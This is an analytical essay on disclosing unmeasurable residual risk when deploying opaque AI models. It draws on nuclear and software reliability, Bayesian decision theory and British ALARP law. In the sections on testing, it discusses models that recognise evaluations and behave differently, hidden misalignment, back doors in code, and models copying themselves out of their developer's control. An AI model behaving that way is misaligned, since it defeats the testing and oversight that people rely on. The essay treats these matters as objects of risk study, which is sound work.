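# Disclosing unquantifiable residual risk when deploying opaque AI systems

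## Residual risk and why some of it cannot be measured

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models' misalignment (behaviour at odds with what their makers intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and increased uncertainty, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The rating described residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it and monitoring what it does. None of them works every time, so releasing a system carries some risk, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is small enough.

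Some residual risk is accepted risk, meaning that someone has assessed it and judged it tolerable. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer that must shut the reactor down in an emergency. The safety requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group's report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission. People can dispute a figure like that or test the computer against it.

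Other residual risk is unquantified, meaning that nobody has given a defensible figure for the probability or the size of the harm. Even the nuclear industry carries some. Littlewood and colleagues name human error, the quality of management and design faults, including software faults, as things that a plant's probabilistic safety analysis cannot readily quantify. An unquantified risk may turn out to be tiny, but a developer that goes ahead despite it has not judged it tolerable in the way the Sizewell engineers could. Because "we accept the residual risk" can describe both cases, a reader can't tell from those words whether anyone has made that judgment.

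### What makes a system opaque

An opaque system is one whose behaviour people cannot predict or explain by inspecting its inner workings. Even in a huge, badly written conventional program, an engineer can find the line that sets off an alarm and work out when it will run. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted to produce the desired outputs. Engineers can read all of these numbers, but they cannot find an equivalent line that determines what the model will do when somebody asks it for help with a poison.

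In its August 2026 report, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Understanding it that well might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist", in the wording Mowshowitz quotes. Because models are opaque, the company was rating a property that nobody can yet look for directly.

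A language model's output is also partly random, so a request it has refused ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth, whereas a conventional program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many queries have a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that had seemed not to work.

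Engineers who cannot inspect a system have to test it as a black box, by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues thought this a poor basis for trust and advised against using neural networks, which include language models, in systems that needed high integrity. Black-box testing leaves part of the risk unmeasured because a failure may be too rare to appear, the model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the testers may not have listed every possible failure.

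### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million leads a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from the public would contain about a hundred. This example comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The scale is realistic, because Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and daily use at billions.

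A test of n independent episodes with no failures can establish, at most, a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p, the true chance of failure in one episode. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, the left side is about −np, and the right side is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n.

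If a developer runs 300,000 test episodes and sees no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. Over 100 million uses, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000, which is little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic. To lower the bound to one expected failure, the developer would need 300 million episodes without a failure, three times the number of uses.

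Higher confidence requires more testing. If a system passes n tests without failure, we can claim a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, but only below 4.6/n with 99% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues therefore estimate that a reactor protection system must meet about 4,600 demands without failure to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. A test at Sizewell B took about five minutes, so 4,600 tests on one rig would take 16 days. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a million would take about 44 years.

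The argument came from software engineering, where two pairs of researchers published versions of it in 1993. One pair, Butler and Finelli, worked at a NASA research centre and wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with aircraft in mind. The usual requirement for aircraft was a failure probability of around one in a billion per flight. At that rate, if a flight lasts ten hours, a single copy of the software would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

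They then examined the shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, the expected time until the last bug that had to be fixed would appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that their small failure probabilities could be multiplied to give a much smaller one. This works only if the versions fail independently, and an earlier experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs had found far more shared failures than independence would predict. AI developers who stack safeguards face the same problem. When a model's training and an output filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, together they miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but one in 1,000 if the same requests defeat both.

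Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets the higher one, and they liked neither option.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much confidence an observer should gain from watching a program run without failure. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run without failure for some number of hours should give it even odds of running that long again. Supporting a longer prediction at the same odds therefore takes a proportionally longer test. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before the test starts, and the test adds little to that belief.

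A developer's good track record helps less than one might hope. If a developer's method has succeeded n times out of n, "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it succeeds again, so ten safe systems in a row leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. The paper concludes that "no solution exists, at present" for showing ultra-high dependability in complex software. Better statistics were not expected to solve the problem, because the evidence itself was missing. A program might well be that reliable, but its makers could not know this until it had been used a very great deal.

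In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the earlier paper's message still stood. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this raised doubts about whether the test equipment and the checking of answers could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other people had read into the earlier paper, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can collect. If a system's makers start with a less stringent requirement because they cannot demonstrate the stricter one, Littlewood and Strigini see that as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk.

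Testers can learn more from each episode if they record near misses. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even when the model does not give one. On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to give a forecast for a much larger number of queries. In their misuse tests, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method has worked across up to three orders of magnitude, which is enough in principle to forecast from the 300,000 episodes above to 100 million uses.

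The forecast can also err in the dangerous direction. On real users' toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found it too low for all eleven language models they tried. They argue that better forecasting cannot always fix this, because a forecaster may see only a model's behaviour on everyday prompts, which sometimes reveals little about how it handles unusual ones. They instead retrained the model so that its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password-guarding game and a simple simulated maze. This method requires a failure that testers can define well enough to score how close the model came to it.

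### Tests that do not resemble use

The 3/n bound assumes that tests contain the same kinds of request as real use, in the same proportions, and that every result is scored correctly. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and Littlewood and Strigini treat it as a condition of any prediction from tests. It is hard but possible to satisfy for a reactor protection system, because engineers know what demands can arise and how often. Nobody knows this for a general-purpose AI model, because users keep finding new uses for it and some deliberately search for prompts that break it.

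Testers also cannot fill the gaps by interpolation. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress to increase. An engineer can at least reason about untested cases when the code is readable, but with an opaque model there is little to reason from except more tests.

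A model that detects tests weakens the assumption much further. A conventional flight-control program gives the same output to the same inputs on a test rig as in the air, but a language model may detect signs that a conversation is an evaluation and respond differently. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model never fails in an episode it recognises as a test, and that it recognises 99% of the developer's 300,000. Only the other 3,000 episodes are then evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the 100 million uses could bring 100,000 failures. The developer does not know what percentage of tests the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, the clean record gives no bound.

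Developers have to fill that gap with judgement. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 report said that test awareness only partly undermines the company's assessments, and expressed less confidence about misalignment confined to particular contexts than about misalignment that would appear everywhere. Mowshowitz replies that test awareness would undermine the assessments much more if a model really were dangerously misaligned. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who relies on the tests, because they would lose most of their value when a model has the dangerous misalignment they are meant to detect.

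### Failures missing from the list

Testers look for the failures they have thought of. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 and failed under launch conditions the software was not written to handle. Littlewood and colleagues use the case to show that engineers can be wrong about which inputs are possible, a mistake that no amount of testing within the expected range will reveal.

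Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the review that followed. A model screened the human side of the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but the discovery led it to believe more strongly that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", which nobody can count.

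Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle an assumption that may be false, which is to treat the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. If the assumption is that the list of failures is complete, the total probability of failure is at most the probability of a listed failure plus the probability that the list is incomplete. Suppose the listed failures have a combined probability of one in a million and the analyst is 99% sure that the list is complete. The upper bound is then slightly over 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the analyst's guess about completeness, so the careful work on the listed failures barely affects it.

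The August 2026 report lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including hidden back doors in code and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz doubts that closing those eight provides much evidence about the risk from a ninth. The company prepared for those eight in particular, so they are not a fair sample of unexpected pathways. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the incompleteness of such lists the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI. They contrast this with medicine, where a new drug may harm the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so the only unknown is how often it occurs.

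### Risk, uncertainty and the decision

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. People facing it may be able to list everything that could happen and still have no basis for saying how likely any of it is.

Rare failures do not quite fit that description, because a clean and representative test puts at least a loose upper bound on how often they occur. If the model may have recognised the test, no such bound is defensible. A failure missing from the list is a worse case than Knight's. Carpenter and colleagues call this case "radical uncertainty", a term they borrow from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King for situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter.

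Developers must still decide whether to deploy a system when some of its risk cannot be measured. The four main views are that they should estimate the risk anyway and act on the number, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, bound it with a range of probabilities, or use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. If they then disclose the risk without a number, it is still unclear whether outsiders and regulators can check the decision, and whether the disclosure protects the developer from liability if the harm occurs.

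## The case for putting a number on it anyway

A developer that cannot measure a risk must still choose whether to deploy the system, hold it back or pay for more protection, and each choice makes sense only if the chance of harm lies within certain limits. People who favour estimating the risk conclude that the developer relies on a probability whether or not it states one, and that critics can challenge that probability only if the developer discloses it. They take the Bayesian view that a probability expresses how confident somebody is in a claim, so people can assign one to an event that has never happened.

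### The safeguard example

A hypothetical example shows how much a decision can depend on the number. A developer stands to gain £100 million by deploying a system, but deployment has a probability p of causing £10 billion of harm. For £40 million, the developer can add a safeguard that halves p. It can also choose not to deploy, and gain and lose nothing.

An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation counts the harm in full, whoever suffers it. In millions of pounds, the expected value of deploying without the safeguard is 100 − 10,000p. With the safeguard, it is 100 − 40 − 10,000(p/2), or 60 − 5,000p.

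If p is 0.001, deploying without the safeguard is worth £90 million and deploying with it is worth £55 million. The safeguard would cost £40 million and remove only £5 million of expected harm. The two options are worth the same when 100 − 10,000p = 60 − 5,000p, which gives p = 0.008. Between 0.008 and 0.012, the developer does best to deploy with the safeguard. Above 0.012, 60 − 5,000p is negative, so the developer does best not to deploy.

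| p | Deploy without safeguard (£m) | Deploy with safeguard (£m) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90 | 55 | Deploy without safeguard |
| 0.005 | 50 | 35 | Deploy without safeguard |
| 0.008 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 0.010 | 0 | 10 | Deploy with safeguard |
| 0.012 | −20 | 0 | Deploy with safeguard, or do not deploy |
| 0.020 | −100 | −40 | Do not deploy |

The developer doesn't need to know p precisely. If it is sure that p is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, it can leave the safeguard out.

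An outsider can also work backwards from the developer's decision to what it must believe about p. If the developer deploys without the safeguard and claims to be maximising expected value, it must think p is no higher than 0.008, and the outsider can ask what evidence supports that. The decision implies only a range, since the developer might believe p is 0.7% or one in a billion, so the slogan that every decision implies a probability is slightly too strong. We would need to see many more of the developer's choices to infer a single number.

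### From choices to probabilities

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to do this in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He first looked for a proposition that a person considers as likely to be true as false and doesn't care about for its own sake. He then used gambles on that proposition to measure how much the person values different outcomes. If they would be equally happy with a sure outcome or the gamble, the value they place on that outcome must be halfway between the values they place on the gamble's two prizes.

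Once Ramsey had those values, he could measure belief in anything else. Suppose a gamble is worth w to someone if an event happens and l if it does not, and they are indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome worth s. Their degree of belief q that the event will happen satisfies s = qw + (1 − q)l, so q = (s − l)/(w − l). For example, if someone values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between a sure £80 and a gamble that pays £100 if the system causes no harm this year and nothing otherwise, they are 80% confident that it will cause no harm this year.

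Ramsey also argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, since people whose beliefs break those laws will accept combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays £60 for a bet that returns £100 if the harm occurs, and another £60 for a bet that returns £100 if it does not, has paid £120 to receive £100.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the argument its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage (1972) starts from seven postulates about preferences between acts. The first, as *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* sets it out, requires a person to be able to rank any two acts consistently. The second, the "sure-thing principle", says that if two acts have the same consequences in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect which act the person prefers. The fourth says that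 if a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, they should have the same preference whatever the prize is. Savage takes this preference to mean that they think the first event more likely.

Savage proved from all seven postulates that a person who satisfies them chooses as if they had exactly one set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each outcome. He derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the person's preferences, while other derivations assume more. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* points out that Cox's theorem, a rival argument, takes as an axiom that plausibility is a real number, and that betting arguments seem to assume people already maximise expected utility.

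The developer can compare the harm with coin tosses. The chance of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, or about 0.0078, which is very close to the probability at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile. If the developer would rather bet on seven heads than on the harm occurring, for the same prize, it thinks p is below about 0.008, even if it says it has no idea what p is.

The theorem makes beliefs consistent, but it doesn't make them accurate. One developer could put p at one in a billion and another at one in fifty, and both could satisfy every postulate. The postulates are also open to dispute. People who favour ranges of probability reject the first one, because they think someone with little evidence may be unable to rank two acts. The statistician Glenn Shafer objected to the project more generally. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument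 by analogy, which compares the person facing a decision to a gambler in a game of pure chance. He thought this analogy was sometimes persuasive and that other arguments were sometimes better. His objection seems fair for opaque AI systems, where nobody knows the rules of the game. But a developer that rejects the analogy still owes people another explanation for deploying its system.

### Building an estimate

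If nobody has seen the harm happen, analysts usually break it into steps that are easier to judge. To draw a fault tree, they start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, using AND and OR gates to show how those failures combine. To draw an event tree, they start from a first failure, such as a burst coolant pipe, and work forwards, adding branches for whether each safety system works or fails. They then estimate a probability for each part and combine the probabilities.

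*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, applies these methods to AI. The analyst examines a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, traces how each could lead to harm, and places the likelihood in a broad band. The suggested formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm.

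Suppose an analyst in the safeguard example puts these at 50%, 2% and 10%. Their product is 0.001, so the developer should deploy without the safeguard. But if the analyst should have made each figure twice as high, and none of those mistakes would look large on its own, the product would be eight times as high, or 0.008, and any further increase would make the safeguard worth buying.

Some of these inputs can come from tests, such as the 3/n bound on a failure rate that a clean and representative test gives. The others usually have to come from experts. In the IDEA protocol, a common procedure, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Analysts turn the answers into probability distributions. To see how widely the total could vary, they run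 a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and combines the values.

### Limits on acceptable risk

An estimate is more useful if somebody has already decided how much risk is too much. Most frontier AI developers have instead set capability thresholds, under which they add safeguards once a model can do certain things. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on the risk itself. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points the use of an AI system can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic aircraft failures is also a limit on risk.

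A limit on p can conflict with expected value. If a regulator capped the chance of the £10 billion harm at 0.005, a developer that estimated p at 0.006 would have to buy the safeguard, although deploying without it would have an expected value £10 million higher. People may want such a cap because they don't trust a developer to weigh its own profits against harm to others.

Koessler and her co-authors argue that a company that fixes a risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also lets the company compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. The main argument against limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Limits also give developers a reason to estimate low. In the safeguard example, a developer that reports 0.007 instead of 0.009 saves £40 million. Koessler and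 her co-authors therefore advise companies to use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mostly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the limits.

Two years later, capability thresholds were still mostly stated in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons work reflect a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

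### The models of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed attempt so far comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the second paper estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage a successful attack would do. It estimates these first for attackers without AI, then for attackers with a model that can solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

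The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which required 50 estimates from each. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five fictional experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage.

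I would not put much weight on the other two. The team attributes their apparent fall in risk partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Where human and simulated experts judged the same scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the team combined all the factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

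The human experts had trouble too. One, who apparently ignored the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, though experts far from the average should presumably have been less sure and given wider ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could find the particular inputs they disagree with.

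Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have done measurable damage before. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the cost of the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya at about $1 billion and $10 billion. In a 2025 survey, they asked security experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to imagine that a freely available AI model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare kind of attack code that such worms need. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Both groups thought the AI model would roughly triple the risk. In the paper's risk model, the top of the 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom, depending on the estimate.

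Agreement on the multiplier helps someone choose a safeguard, but the choice also depends on the starting level of damage. The median respondents expected worms to cause $10 billion to $15 billion in total damage in a year without any further AI progress. The historical record suggests about $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' figures implausible.

Biological risk provides a better check, because researchers have tested some of the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most respondents expected AI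 to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The experts also overestimated how much language models would help novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with only the internet. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, and superforecasters did best, at 16%.

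These results support using numbers in one respect. The forecasters found out that they were wrong and by how much, which they could not have done if they had only predicted that AI would help novices "significantly". When they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. But the trial tested only one of the steps that could lead to an outbreak. Nobody can score the outbreak forecast until 2028, and even then a year without an outbreak would hardly distinguish 0.2% from 0.02%.

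The spread in those outbreak forecasts would matter in a decision like the safeguard example. Before the trial results, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. If a developer received the same spread of answers about p, anyone who used the median of 0.3% would deploy without the safeguard, but anyone who believed 1% would buy it.

The developer would also have to choose how to combine the answers, which can change the result. An expected-value calculation that gives every expert equal weight uses the mean, which a few high answers can pull far above the median. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers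 to the same question ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, but models trained on similar text may share the same errors.

Another limitation of broad surveys is that they don't measure how much risk a single deployment adds, which a developer needs to know. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated over three rounds how severe the harm from various AI risks would be within five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the headline result as a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe is defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate covers all AI systems together.

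### False precision

A figure such as 0.001 looks like a measurement even when it comes from multiplying three guesses. The nuclear industry had a long argument about this. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites, and gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

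The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the error bounds on the study's probabilities were "greatly understated", though it could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. Among other things, it criticised the treatment of failures with a shared cause. As with an AI developer's stacked safeguards, the chance of two systems failing together depends on how closely their failures are linked. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both may fail together anywhere from once in a million demands to once in 1,000. When Rasmussen's team did not know how close the link was, it sometimes used the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about 1 in 32,000, with little reason to think that figure was right.

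AI risk models have the same weakness. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, as Jackson and colleagues note, and most current models assume that none are.

In the safeguard example, a developer with an estimate of 0.001 and an error factor of five would deploy without the safeguard, since even the top of its range, 0.005, is below 0.008. If the true factor were ten, the top of the range would be 0.01, and the safeguard would be worth buying. If it were twenty, the top would be 0.02, and the developer should not deploy. Understating the error bounds can therefore do more damage than a poor central estimate, because it can lead people to think they no longer need to investigate the risk.

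In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the Lewis group had also praised the method, and wanted regulators to use fault trees and event trees more. Two months after the Commission's statement, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Its analysis had pointed to the right kind of accident even though nobody could trust its estimate of overall risk, and regulators later came to use such analyses routinely. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, compares today's AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975 and expresses hope for the same gradual improvement.

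Bayesians can answer the Lewis group's criticism directly by including doubts about the analysis in the estimate. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in the analysis that gave 0.001, and thinks that p would be 0.1 if the analysis is wrong. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, so it should now buy the safeguard. Reporting this figure is more honest than reporting 0.001 alone. However, as with an incomplete list of failures, nearly all of the total comes from guesses, and a developer that preferred not to spend £40 million could easily choose lower ones.

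The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on risks in food, takes a more practical approach in its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*. Its assessors list everything they are uncertain about and, as far as they can, express the combined effect as a probability or a range, using expert judgement where data are lacking. A standard scale assigns probability ranges to words, so "unlikely" means 10% to 33%. Assessors separately describe whatever they could not quantify and state that their conclusion depends on the assumptions they made about it.

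The guidance also tells assessors not to call an unquantified uncertainty "negligible" or "unlikely" to matter. Anyone who can say that has already judged its size, and should give that judgement as a number. By this standard, a developer could not rate a risk "low" and also claim that nobody can quantify it. Anthropic, which changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, would need to give at least a rough range for each rating.

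As a further precaution, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that assessors say whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. Readers could then distinguish a probability of 0.001 based on years of operating records from one based on an afternoon's discussion.

These measures deal with most of the objection about false precision, but deciding whether to deploy is a harder problem. The finding "The probability of harm is 0.001, assuming that the model did not recognise our tests" may be sound, but the developer also needs to know what happens if the assumption is false. It can reasonably act on the number when the unquantified risks are minor. With an opaque model, those risks may include hidden misalignment and failures that nobody has listed, which could account for most of the risk.

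SaferAI started with cyberattacks partly because they are suited to quantification. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that cyberattacks and loss of control over AI both differ greatly from the nuclear case. A member of the SaferAI team agreed about loss of control but was less sure about cyberattacks.

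## The case for reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, people who create a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call a risk at this point "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The duty applies whether or not anyone has measured the risk, which makes it attractive for opaque systems. A safety inspector would ask whether the developer could reasonably have done more to reduce the risk, and would not need an estimate of its probability.

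### Edwards and the burden of proof

The standard definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of such roads. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not reasonably practicable, according to a case summary from CASCAIDr (2017), a British legal-advice charity.

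In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The law excused the owner only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". He added that the owner had to weigh them before the accident, which the Coal Board had not done. A developer that works out its reasons only after something has gone wrong would fail in the same way.

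The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the idea to almost every employer. It requires them to run their businesses without exposing the public to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The employment minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

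The courts have read section 40 strictly. In *R v Davies* (2002), the owner of a plant hire firm appealed against his conviction over the death of a subcontractor under a reversing digger. The Court of Appeal held that defendants must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they had done all that was reasonably practicable. It accepted that a jury might therefore convict despite having a reasonable doubt. It thought this fair because such defendants have chosen to work in a regulated field, usually for gain, and know the relevant facts. In complicated cases, they may also be the only ones with the relevant expertise. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a case about a nursing home resident who died after staff bathed her in scalding water, the court refused to reopen the question because the House of Lords had since approved *Davies*.

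The prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, but it does not have to quantify its probability. In a 1993 case against the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risks" in this part of the Act means "the possibility of danger".

The reasons given in *Davies* apply only partly to an AI developer. The developer knows what its safeguards cost and which tests it ran, and it employs many of the people who understand the model best. But nobody knows the chance of hidden misalignment, so a careful developer might still be unable to prove its case. The remaining justification is that the developer chose to deploy the system and expected to profit from it.

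The Act already covers some uses of AI. In January 2026, the board of the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), noted that employers must manage workplace risks from AI like any others (HSE, 2026). It is less clear how the Act would apply to a company that releases a general-purpose model to the public, and the Act does not protect people from purely financial harm. For frontier developers, ALARP is therefore mainly a method that they or a future regulator could adopt.

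### Tolerable and intolerable risks

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE divided risks into three bands and gave guideline figures for the risk of death.

| Band | Annual risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
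| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty continues |

The upper limits rarely matter in practice because the risks in most industries are well below them. Construction workers' annual risk of death in 1999/2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000.

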